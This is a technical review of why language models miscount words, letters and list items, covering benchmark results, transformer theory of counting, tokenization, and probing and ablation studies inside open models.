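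The lists fall into four length ranges, with 20 lists per range for each kind of item. The shortest have 7 to 17 items and the longest 550 to 650. Ríos-García and colleagues scored only exact answers. Their main measure, the semantic gap, is a model's accuracy on its best kind of item minus its accuracy on its worst:

| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 |
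| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 |

The gap of more than 40 points that the study highlights applies only to o3. Even if all six kinds were equally hard for a model, it would show some gap, because the gap is measured between the highest and lowest of its six results. With 80 lists per result and an even chance of getting each answer right, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 14 points. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are therefore weak evidence that some kinds are harder than others, but luck is unlikely to explain the gaps for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

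Ríos-García and colleagues then looked for simpler causes of the gap, such as differences in item length. A chemical name takes about 41 tokens on average and a city name about three, so a list of chemicals is much longer than a list of the same number of cities. When the researchers gave all lists roughly the same number of tokens, every model still had a gap of more than 25 points. The drawback of this control is that a list of cities then contains far more items than a list of chemicals.

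Naming the separator in the question hardly changed the gaps of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and putting tags around every item did not help them either. In another control, the models had to add tags to the list themselves and return it. All except o3 did this better than they counted, which suggests that they could often tell the items apart and still get the total wrong.

These controls show that list format alone doesn't cause the gaps of the two stronger models, but they don't establish that meaning is the cause, although the study's title implies it is. To test meaning directly, Ríos-García and colleagues shuffled the tokens inside each item, which turns a city's name into nonsense but keeps its tokens. Accuracy changed substantially, which they took as evidence that meaning matters. But when they also named the separator, the results were similar to those for the unshuffled lists. They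 write in the appendix that models may be responding to the distribution of tokens and not to what the tokens mean.

When Ríos-García and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o3, its accuracy hardly changed and its gap tended to grow. For each of the four models, more than half of the wrong answers were multiples of ten.

The researchers also compared versions of an older model, Tulu 2 13B, further trained on different data. None of this training was about counting, and overall accuracy stayed between 20 and 22 percent in the three versions they plotted. Accuracy varied more for individual types of item. After training on one set of conversations, it rose from 20 to 30 percent for phone numbers and fell from 16 to 9 percent for addresses. A second training method with the same data gave 23 percent for phone numbers, so part of the change may be noise.

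### The test with a Python tool

In the last WhatCounts experiment, three of the models could run Python code. They had to submit each list, with a count of its items, to a simulated service that checked whether the count matched the number of items submitted. The model could make up to five tool calls in total.

Accuracy rose, but the gap between kinds of item also grew. A program counts chemicals as easily as cities, but the gap could still grow because the model had to copy the list from the prompt into its Python code, then write it again for the service. If it dropped an item while copying, the program would return a correct count of an incomplete list. The instructions also allowed the model to submit a number without using Python.

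The check has the same weakness. A model that leaves out three addresses and reports how many remain would pass, because its list and its count are both short by three. In the constructed example, the five quotations and the answer "five" would also pass.

### From lists to a word in prose

The tasks differ in ways that matter for a question about "light":

| Test | Text | Items to ignore | Position of the question | Standard for a correct answer |
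|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier LLMs* word counting | Wikipedia paragraphs | all other words | before the text | every count exact in one of five tries |
| Dai and Fan, first version | one repeated symbol | none | before the row | average error below 5 percent |
| Dai and Fan, latest version | one repeated symbol | none | before the row | exact number |
| WhatCounts | different items of one kind | none | after the list | exact number |

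Only WhatCounts puts the question last, as a user does when pasting in a passage and then asking how often "light" appears. The only test in the table that uses prose names the words to count before giving the text, which may make the task easier.

The totals differ even more. The word "light" occurs three times in the example, and nearly every model that Dai and Fan tested can count three identical items, so the limits they measured can't explain a wrong answer of five. In prose, the model also has to find the occurrences among other words, which rows of a single symbol don't require.

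Dai and Fan also ran tests that included items to ignore. They gave six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rows in which the target item was mixed with others, and asked for direct answers. The models were right in only 10 to 48 percent of cases, although they could easily count the same totals in rows of identical items. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers, was affected much less. In six tasks with rows or grids of mixed digits, its capacity stayed between 238 and 340, compared with 352 for identical items. Most of these tasks also required it to apply a rule first.

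So a model that answers directly can make errors in picking out the right items long before the total becomes large. Prose has difficulties that these rows lack, such as capitals and longer words like "lightly". But the occurrences in prose are in different sentences, unlike identical letters in a row, so a model that writes them down can find each one again in the text.

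## What theory says a transformer can count

A transformer is the stack of attention and multi-layer perceptrons in a chat model. A proof about transformers can show that some choice of weights would count correctly, or that no choice could. Most of the difficulty these proofs describe arises because attention averages rather than adds.

### An average gives a share

Suppose an attention head reads a text of $n$ tokens in which "light" occurs $c$ times. If its query matches every key equally well, each token gets the weight $1/n$. Let the value be 1 for "light" and 0 for every other token. The head then returns

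$$\sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, v_s = \frac{c}{n}$$

This is the share of tokens that are "light", $c/n$, not their number, $c$. Pasting the text in twice doubles both $c$ and $n$, so the share stays the same. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a layer with no information about positions therefore gives the same output for both texts, although the correct counts differ.

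To get the count, the model also has to recover $n$. It can do this if a marker occurs exactly once, for instance at the start of the text, because the same averaging gives that marker a share of $1/n$. Dividing the first share, $c/n$, by $1/n$ gives $c$. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) have to approximate this division.

Some questions need only the shares. For example, a model can tell whether "light" occurs more often than "door" by comparing their shares, because both have the same $n$.

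In a text of $n$ tokens, one more occurrence raises the share by $1/n$. A fourth occurrence raises it from 0.03 to 0.04 in a text of 100 tokens, but only from 0.0003 to 0.0004 in a text of 10,000. A computer can store such small numbers accurately, but the model adds the share to a residual stream that may already hold much larger ones. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If the model adds the share to a 1, a step of 0.01 still changes the stored value, but with steps of 0.0001, nearly 80 successive counts round to the same value. The model can avoid this by first multiplying the share by a large weight, but the weight it needs grows with the length of the text.

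### Why the weights grow with length

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, work out this growth for a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text. All letters share one symbol, so a large vocabulary plays no part. An end marker gets $\gamma$ times the attention weight of one space. In a text that consists only of $c$ spaces, the spaces then receive this fraction of the attention:

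$$\lambda_c = \frac{c}{c+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the values for zero, one, two and three spaces are 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The value rises by only 0.0001 from 99 to 100 spaces. A read-out that multiplies by a fixed number can't turn these values into correct counts, because that would require the value to rise by the same amount with each space.

A larger $\gamma$ makes the steps more even but smaller. With $\gamma = 20{,}000$, each additional space adds about 0.00005, and the read-out has to multiply by 20,000. The largest error for texts of up to 100 symbols is then just under one half, so rounding gives the right count every time. In general, $\gamma$ has to grow with the square of the maximum length. The weight vectors only have to grow in proportion to the length, because the multiplication by $\gamma$ is split across two of them.

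The difficulty comes from the division by total attention, since the same layer without it counts exactly at any length with fixed weights. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a model, can slow or speed up how fast the weights have to grow. If the model rescales the embeddings before attention and has no learned scale, no weights work beyond a certain length.

A chat model scores the possible next tokens rather than rounding a number. This is closer to a second read-out that Shaffy and colleagues study, which gives each count its own score. With this read-out, the weights can stay bounded at every length, but the gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks as texts get longer. In trained models, it fell from about 0.001 for texts of up to 100 symbols to 0.000001 for texts of up to 1,000. Large counts therefore remain hard to tell apart, in this case because of limited precision.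 Shaffy and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their one-layer results extend to large models.

### When token vectors overlap

A chat model must be able to count any word, not just one symbol. Yehudai and colleagues study a task in which the model must state how many times the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence. Their main result concerns the vocabulary size $m$ and the embedding dimension $d$, which is the length of the list of numbers representing each token.

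If the embedding dimension $d$ is at least the vocabulary size $m$, each token can have its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The average of the embeddings then gives each token's share of the text, and a model that has the text's length can calculate any token's exact count. One layer with one attention head and an MLP of width $d$ is enough for this.

If $m$ is larger than $d$, the tokens cannot all have a coordinate to themselves. In this example, four words share two dimensions:

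| Word | Vector | Amount it adds to the reading for "light" |
|---|---|---|
| light | (1, 0) | 1 |
| door | (0, 1) | 0 |
| lamp | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| hall | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |

A text with "light" once and "lamp" five times has the sum (4, 4) and a reading of 4 for "light", although the word occurs only once. A text with "door" once and "hall" five times has the same sum and length, and so the same average. A later layer that receives only this average can't tell the two texts apart, so it must miscount "light" in at least one of them.

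With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. If a model has 4,096 dimensions and at least 8,192 tokens, and all token vectors have length 1, two of them must overlap by at least 0.011. A text that repeats one of these two tokens 1,000 times shifts the reading for the other by 11 or more. Repeating a single token is the worst case, though. In a text of 1,000 different words with random vectors, the overlaps largely cancel, and the reading is typically off by about 0.5.

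Attention can also avoid most of the overlap by focusing on copies of a single token. The last token can give a high score to copies of itself and a low score to everything else, so that each of the $c$ copies receives a weight close to $1/c$. A position marker on the last token lets the model read this weight, and an MLP turns $1/c$ into $c$. In the question about "light", the word in the question could select the copies, but the model would have to subtract one because the count would include that word.

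This method separates small counts better than large ones, because 1/3 and 1/4 are far apart, whereas 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues construct an MLP that uses four neurons for each possible count. They prove that the width must grow in proportion to the length of the text, but only for MLPs with one hidden layer.

### The general theorem and its assumptions

For transformers with any number of layers, Yehudai and colleagues prove that some sequence exists for which the error is at least

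$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^{L}\, R}{m^{1/d} - 1}$$

The sequence has $N$ copies of one token, followed by the token to be counted. $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads in each layer. The theorem assumes that no embedding is longer than $R$, that no value matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor of $K_1$, and that no MLP increases the difference between two inputs by more than a factor of $K_2$. The analysis leaves out normalisation.

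The proof uses the two tokens whose vectors are closest together. One sequence repeats the first token $N$ times, the other repeats the second, and both end with the first. The inputs are similar, but the correct answers differ by about $N$. A model can only get both right by magnifying the small difference, which takes large weights. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that exact counting becomes numerically unstable and practically impossible to learn when the vocabulary exceeds the dimension. Their theorem proves only that the weights must grow. They infer that training then fails, and support this with experiments.

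The part about vocabulary is weak for models of realistic size. The proof bounds the distance between the two closest vectors by $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$, where $m$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the number of dimensions. But two vectors of length at most $R$ can never be more than $2R$ apart, so the bound adds nothing unless $m$ is larger than $2^d$. That takes only five tokens in two dimensions, but more than $10^{19}$ in 64. A model with 4,096 dimensions can give 200,000 tokens random vectors of which no two overlap by much more than 0.1. The difficulty from input length remains, because the correct answers still differ by about $N$.

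### Models trained from scratch

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers, with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, on random sequences of 50, 100 or 200 tokens drawn from vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The error grew with the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Adding dimensions, layers and heads raised the vocabulary size at which the models failed.

The study describes a sharp transition where the vocabulary size exceeds the dimension, but the measured decline is gradual. Part of this decline comes from the error measure, which divides the error by the expected count. In a sequence of 100 tokens, each token occurs about six times on average if the vocabulary has 16 tokens, but only 0.2 times if it has 512, so the same miscount produces a larger measured error with the larger vocabulary. Sequence length had a clearer effect. Models trained on sequences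 of 50 tokens failed as soon as the test sequences were longer.

Four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters also had to count items in lists of 5 to 30, answering directly. The errors of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 rose steeply with list length. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included much more code, mathematics or synthetic data, did much better. Each list contained at most eight different items, and eight vectors easily fit at right angles in the models' thousands of dimensions. The vectors did not have to overlap, so the differences between the models more likely come from training.

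Xu and Ma found no clear link between GPT-4o's accuracy on single words and the number of different letters in them. This is evidence against a simple rule that more different symbols lead to more errors, but an alphabet of 26 letters is too small to test the theorem.

### What written steps change

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) argues that a transformer cannot count using only its internal computation, because a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of steps. This holds for a running count that goes up by one per layer, but not for counting in general, since attention can take in all occurrences at once.

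If the model writes down the running count after each item, it only has to find the next item and add one, rather than compute one precise average. With enough written steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation.

The theory assumes the model carries out each step correctly. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason in writing, its error still grew with the length of the list. In one reply it went through a list of 20 numbers to count the 2s, wrote down a 2 that was not in the list, and reached seven instead of six. In others it wrote a short program and then made up the program's output, although it could not run code.

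### The tokenization explanation

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) repeats the popular explanation of the "strawberry" error, that the model never receives the word as a sequence of letters. If the tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three numbers that don't show the letters. To count the r's, it must have learned that these tokens contain one, none and two of them.

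*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) shows that splitting a word into tokens does not destroy the information needed to count its letters. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, and the vocabulary is finite, so a table with one entry per token would be enough. But the model has to learn that table from text that rarely spells words out. Tokenization therefore plausibly makes counting letters harder, but not impossible.

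Whole words, by contrast, are often single tokens. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured about 1.2 tokens per word for English sentences with Gemma 3's tokenizer, so at least four in five words were single tokens. Rare words take more. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) gives nine tokens in Claude and five in Gemini for "antidisestablishmentarianism". For a common word such as "light", the model mainly has to treat a few forms as the same word.

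The explanation makes predictions that experiments can check:

- Giving the model each letter as a separate token should make letter counts much more accurate.
- Cutting the same word in different places should change the accuracy.
- Common words that always have the same token should cause few errors, and most errors should involve rare words or changes of form.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first prediction in 2024. They gave GPT-4o mini 1,000 random strings of a's and b's in each of three length ranges, sometimes with separators that made every letter its own token. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly, in percent:

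| Letters | Answer | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped into tokens | direct | 30.1 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| One token each | direct | 50.7 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| Grouped into tokens | with written steps | 45.7 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| One token each | with written steps | 96.8 | 81.6 | 56.1 |

Separate tokens greatly improved accuracy when the model wrote out its steps. When it answered directly, they helped only with the shortest strings, and accuracy on the longest was close to guessing with or without them. The separators changed the text as well as its tokenization, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of tokenization.

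Later results are mixed. Xu and Ma changed the tokenization inside open models to split the word into letters without adding separators, but accuracy did not improve. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) asked seven models for direct answers about strings of 4 to 10 characters. In letter counting, correctness had an average correlation of only −0.05 with the number of tokens, compared with −0.31 with the true count and −0.21 with the string's length. Tokenization mattered more when the models had to locate a letter, which was harder when the token containing it was longer.

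*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that letter counts are less accurate for words with more tokens. Longer words usually have more tokens and more letters, so this trend alone doesn't show which of them matters. The trend also contradicts the simplest form of the tokenization explanation, in which single-token words should be the hardest because their letters are the most hidden.

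The third prediction fails for whole words. Models miscounted common words in Wikipedia paragraphs even when each word was always tokenized the same way, and *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that lists were easier to count when their items had about four times as many tokens.

### What a proof can say about a list of ten

Proofs of this kind describe what happens as texts grow without limit. They give good reason to expect large counts to be harder than small ones, and to expect that a model trained on short texts may fail on long ones. They don't give the count at which a particular model fails, and models with the same basic architecture have very different measured limits.

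A theory can correctly predict that a transformer will fail without correctly explaining why. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of transformers with experiments on 19 tasks, and none of the theories matched all the results. Several correctly predict that transformers fail to tell whether a count is odd or even, and their explanation is that no suitable weights exist. But the small models tested could not even fit their training examples, which suggests that training failed to find a solution.

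The opposite happened when the task was to decide whether a sequence contains more ones than zeros. Small transformers trained on sequences of up to 32 symbols still solved it at 256. None of the five large language models solved it at 128 symbols with reasoning turned off, although a much smaller transformer can solve it. GPT-5 solved it with reasoning turned on.

A list of ten is well within the capacity of one layer. In the construction by Shaffy and colleagues, $\gamma = 200$ is enough to count up to ten with an error below one half. In the one by Yehudai and colleagues, the MLP needs about forty neurons, and one layer of a large model has thousands. So when a deployed model miscounts ten items, the cause must be what it learned or how it uses what it learned. Venkatesh found that some models that miscount ten repeated words give the right number when commas replace the spaces between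 them. Commas usually make the input longer, so they should have made the task harder if the models lacked capacity.

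## What probes and interventions show inside a model that miscounts

A model that miscounts ten words may never have formed the right count, or it may have formed it and then written a different number. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models because they can read and change every number in the residual stream while the model runs. Several studies from 2026 conclude that the count is present inside the model but doesn't reach the answer. How well the evidence supports this conclusion depends on what their methods can measure.

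### Probes, layer readouts and ablation

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal numbers. They run the model on prompts with known counts and save the residual stream $h$ at one layer and one position, usually the last token before the answer. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the prediction $\hat{c}$ comes close to the true count $c$, and test the result on prompts that they left out of the fitting. The usual score is $R^2$:

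$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat{c})^2}{\sum (c-\bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average count. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For lists of 3 to 15 words, a score of 0.99 means a typical error of about 0.4 words, so rounding usually gives the right number. A score of 0.84 means a typical error of about 1.5 words. Because the probe is not part of the model, a high score shows that the probe can read the count from the stream, but not that the model does.

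A layer-by-layer readout, also called the logit lens, shows which number scores highest after a given layer. It applies the model's output step, which normally turns the final state into token scores, to the stream after an earlier layer. The readout needs no training, and it shows roughly at which layer a wrong number begins to score highest. But early layers may hold information in a form that the output step can't decode, so a number missing from the readout may still be present in the stream.

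Ablation switches off one part of the model, such as the MLP in one layer, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over other prompts. If the answer changes, the part had some influence on it. That doesn't necessarily mean the part caused the error, because later layers were trained with its output present and may go wrong without it. A more specific test is to insert activations from a prompt with a different count and check whether the answer moves towards that count.

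### Ten repeated words

In May 2026 Venkatesh gave five small models a list of the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces, and asked for the number only. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly. With greedy decoding, each model gave the same answer in all ten runs.

Both Llama models gave a default number, meaning the same wrong number for different true counts. The 1B model kept answering 8 as the list grew, and the 3B model answered 14 once the list reached ten words. Beyond about 30 words the answers drifted upwards, and for lists of 35 to 40 words the 3B model gave numbers above 40.

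Small changes to the prompt could stop a model from giving its default answer. The 1B model answered 8 whether the repeated word was "apple", "cat" or "the", but 10 when the list repeated the digit 1 or 0. The 3B model answered 14, 8 or 10 depending on how the question was worded. It was right whenever commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. The study contradicts itself on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its main results show commas correcting the answer, but its appendix reports that no separator did.

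Venkatesh trained the probes on 13 prompts that differed only in the number of repeated words, from 3 to 15. In the 1B model, $R^2$ was above 0.99 from the first layer on, including the layers in which the wrong 8 appeared. In the 3B model it fell to 0.93 by the last layer. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly even though its $R^2$ fell further, to 0.84, so a better probe score does not mean a better answer.

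The readout traced the 8 to the MLP in layer 14 of the 1B model's 16 layers. Numbers became the leading candidates only in layer 13, and 12 ranked first going into layer 14, where the MLP replaced it with 8. The correct 10 remained among the five highest-scoring tokens but did not overtake the 8. In the 3B model, 14 became the top candidate at layer 22 of 28, 10 replaced it at layer 24, and the MLP at layer 26 returned 14 to first place.

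The readout doesn't quite support Venkatesh's conclusion that a late MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count. In the 1B model, the number that the MLP replaced was 12 at every tested length from 8 to 15 words, so it did not follow the count. In the 3B model, 10 was the leading number in the stream entering layer 26 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve words, although it is correct only for ten.

The ablations give a more useful result:

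| Number of words | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1B model, late MLP set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3B model, late MLP set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 3B model, late MLP set to an average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the MLP never produced a right answer, and for eight words it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But in the 3B model, when Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average over lists of different words, the answers rose with the length of the list. Three of the six were right and the other three were off by one. A signal that grows with the list had evidently reached that layer, and the MLP had kept it from determining the answer. This is the study's best evidence for its conclusion, but it comes from six prompts in one model.

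### Default numbers in larger models

For *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, published in September 2026, researchers at George Washington University gave seven larger models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt contained a list of 3 to 15 items in brackets and asked how many there were. The lists came in five kinds, including common English words and random strings of letters and digits. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns are for common words:

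| Model | Right, common words | Right, random strings | Share of errors that are too low | Most frequent wrong answers | Probe right when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86 | 93 | 11 | 13, 14, 15 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 92 | 46 | 12, 14, 8 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58 | 77 | 75 | 12, 13, 8 | 89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45 | 70 | 92 | 12, 6, 8 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 54 | 99 | 11, 10, 12 | 96 |
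| Gemma 2 27B | 38 | 46 | 94 | 10, 11, 12 | 90 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30 | 45 | 95 | 11, 8, 9 | 95 |

Every model counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, although the strings take about four times as many tokens. The strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

Qwen2.5-32B did much better on even lengths than on odd ones. These are its results for common words, in percent:

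| Number of words | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65 | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Probe right | 98 | 93 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 88 | 93 |

The model tended to answer 12 for lists of 11 words and 14 for lists of 15. In one example with 11 items, the researchers supplied the leading "1" of the answer, and the model gave "2" a probability of 88.5 percent and the correct "1" only 11.1 percent. A gradual loss of precision in longer lists can't explain this pattern, because it would make 12 words harder to count than 11.

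Other models made different errors. Llama 3.1 70B almost always counted too low. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model tested for comparison, gave the same number for most of the longer lists, so it was right when a list had that many items. If a test uses only one list length, a default number can therefore look like a correct count.

Some of these habits exist before a model learns to follow instructions. On common words, the gap between even and odd lengths was 47 percentage points in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and 77 points in the chat version. The researchers could not find the source of the default numbers in the training data. In a sample of 50,000 documents used to train OLMo, the frequency of a number did not predict the model's accuracy on lists of eight or more items.

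The errors also depend on how the list is presented. When the researchers placed the items in a paragraph about a warehouse inventory, Qwen2.5-32B gave the right answer for only 13 percent of the even-length lists. Results for bracketed lists may therefore be a poor guide to how a model counts in prose.

### What the probe scores mean

The probe results in the table come from 520 lists of common words. When a model miscounted, a probe on its last layer still recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time. Chance and an uneven mix of list lengths can't explain this accuracy. A probe trained on shuffled counts was right about 7 percent of the time, and always guessing the most common true count among the miscounted lists would have been right 11 to 26 percent of the time.

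The researchers also trained a probe to predict the number that the model would write. When the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted its answer in only 40 to 76 percent of cases. The researchers take this comparison as further evidence that the true count survives in the stream. But the result also shows that a linear probe can miss information that the model uses. If a number is a single token, the model computes it directly from the state that the probe reads, so with greedy decoding that state fully determines the answer. A probe may also pick up information that the model ignores.

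To test whether a late MLP caused the errors, the researchers multiplied its output by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its strength. They used half of the errors on odd-length lists to find the layer where this worked best, then tested that layer on the other half. This corrected about 20 percent of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B, 25 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B. Gemma makes similar errors on odd-length lists, so similar errors may have different internal causes in different models.

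Even in Qwen, the change was a poor repair. It corrected 84 of the 32B model's answers but spoilt 182 that had been right. An early trial on eight errors per model had looked far better, correcting six of the eight in Qwen2.5-32B and about 69 percent in Gemma. The researchers attributed Gemma's early figure to selection, since they had picked the best of many layers on the same few examples. Results from one or a few prompts, including those for the 3B Llama model, need similar caution.

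### Count or position

In both studies, the count rises with the length of the prompt. Each "apple" is one token, as is each common word in the larger study's printed examples, so every added word moves the last token one position further along. A model needs information about position to process word order, and a probe that reads only this information could get the right count by subtracting a constant. Shuffled labels and unseen lists don't rule this out, but testing the probe on lists whose items vary in token length could. The larger study describes such a transfer test in its methods but gives no figures for it.

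One of Venkatesh's tests suggests that Qwen2.5-3B's correct count of ten apples may have come partly from the length of the list. When "banana" replaced one of the apples, all five models gave a wrong number of apples, and Qwen2.5-3B again answered 10. It answered 0 for a list of only bananas, so it did not ignore the words altogether. Length would not help much with the question about "light", because two passages of the same length can contain the word a different number of times.

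Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, used prompts that paired a short passage with a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Garcia varied the number of cats separately from the passage length, and also varied the spacing and the number of other animals, such as dogs. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on the last token, with its output rounded, gave the right count for 96 percent of new prompts as early as layer 2. Position alone predicts the count much less well in these passages than in the lists, so this result is stronger evidence that the model represents a count.

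Even so, the signal may not be general. Garcia trained one probe on these artificial passages and another on more varied everyday prompts, and the two used almost unrelated directions in the stream. The cosine between the directions was 0.114, compared with 1 for identical directions. The model seems to encode a count differently in different kinds of text.

Dai and Fan also separated count from length, using rows that mixed a target item with other items. In six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, they could read both quantities, and the directions for the two were nearly at right angles, so a probe for the number of target items was not simply measuring the row's length.

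### Whether the output can read the count

Garcia explains miscounts by the geometry of the output step. To score a digit $k$, the model multiplies its final state $h$ by a row of weights $w_k$ that belongs to that digit. If the count is stored along a direction $u$, a change of size $\Delta$ along $u$ changes the digit's score by

$$\Delta\,(w_k \cdot u)$$

When $w_k$ and $u$ are at right angles, the count has no effect on the score. In Qwen3-8B, the average absolute cosine between the count direction and the rows for number tokens was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token the model was about to write gave 0.115, so information the model uses can line up with the output rows. Garcia concludes that "the model knows the count" but that its output step can't read it.

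Retraining only the rows for the digits 1 to 9 partly supports this. When Garcia restricted the answer to those nine digits, retraining raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent. When the model could write freely, accuracy after retraining was 0 percent because the model no longer produced a digit within the allowed length. Most of the remaining errors in the restricted test were on counts of four and above.

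The low starting accuracy is partly an effect of the test. The unmodified model's most probable next token was never a digit in any of the 600 test prompts, because the model tends to begin with words such as "Let's see". Its accuracy of 13.7 percent, close to the 11 percent expected from guessing, was measured by forcing it to choose a digit at that point. On everyday prompts, when it could use up to 15 tokens, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7 percent of the time. The count direction was just as poorly aligned with the digit rows on those prompts, with an average cosine of 0.015, so misalignment can't by itself explain why the model fails.

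Garcia also trained small additions to the model's attention weights on counting prompts, which raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2 to 83.1 percent. Similar additions to the MLPs reached 96 percent in a test with one random seed, although the correct digit still ranked only about 3,400th in the readout at the last layer. So a model can learn to give the right count without the change in alignment that the geometric explanation requires.

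### A length that a model does use

A study of line breaks shows what stronger evidence looks like. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which emails, source code and court rulings often have. The model has to predict a break whenever the next word won't fit. In one example, the lines hold about 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, so "tin" still fits but "aluminum" has to go on the next line.

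A linear probe could read the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after the first layer, but Gurnee and colleagues did not conclude that the model stores the count along one direction. They averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a curve that winds through about six dimensions. A probe for a single direction captures only part of such a curve. They also report that their first probes made little progress because they had trained them on quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

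The researchers then tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the dimensions that contain it at an early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In the 42-character example, they replaced the part of the stream that encodes the count with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break. Other attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. The model therefore tracks length and uses it to predict line breaks, which a probe score alone could not have established.

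The model's count appears to be approximate. Probes trained to predict the number of characters were typically off by about five, which the researchers attribute partly to noise in the model's own representation. An error of that size would ruin an answer about how often "light" occurs, but it matters less for line breaks, which Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted in the right places with high probability by the third line of a text.

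Training may explain much of the difference. Text with fixed line widths gives a model constant practice in turning a length into a line break. The model rarely has to turn a count into a digit, since most digits in ordinary text belong to dates, numbered lists and the like. Garcia tested a related idea by training the digit rows of Qwen3-8B on sums such as "3+4=7". Counting accuracy fell from 24.5 to 18 percent. The same kind of training on counting prompts raised it to 51.5 percent, so general practice with digits was not enough.

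### Lost, or unable to reach the answer

Dai and Fan changed the count signal inside their six models, much as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks. They first edited the stream at the last token before the answer, moving it along the direction from which a probe can read the count. This almost never changed the answer. When they instead copied in the whole final state from a prompt with a different count, the model gave that prompt's answer, even if they reset the part that the probe reads. So at this position, the model does not take its answer from the part of the state where the probe finds the count.

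Changes earlier in the prompt had more effect. In three of the six models, shifting the count signal at every item, from the middle layers on, moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 times the size of the shift. Random shifts of the same size did little. The count-signal shift had no effect in the other three models.

In another experiment, Dai and Fan replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a row of a different length. The model then had to keep counting through further items. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the answer continued exactly from the inserted count in 10 of 13 cases. In two other models, it did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. This is direct evidence that some models carry a running count across the items and use it for the answer. It also weakens the conclusions drawn from probes at the last token, where the readable count may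 be a by-product.

Models lose part of the count in long rows. Within the range that a model can count, a probe on an early layer matched the exact number 69 to 96 percent of the time, but its accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower at the last layer. Beyond that range, the probe could not read the exact number from any layer that Dai and Fan tested. The early reading still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the reading at the last layer fell as the true count rose.

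Letter counting involves a mixture of both problems. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested 12 models on how often a letter occurs in a word, with true counts of one, two and three equally common. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", another default number, while those of Llama spread their answers almost evenly. Most chat versions switched between "1" and "2". Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

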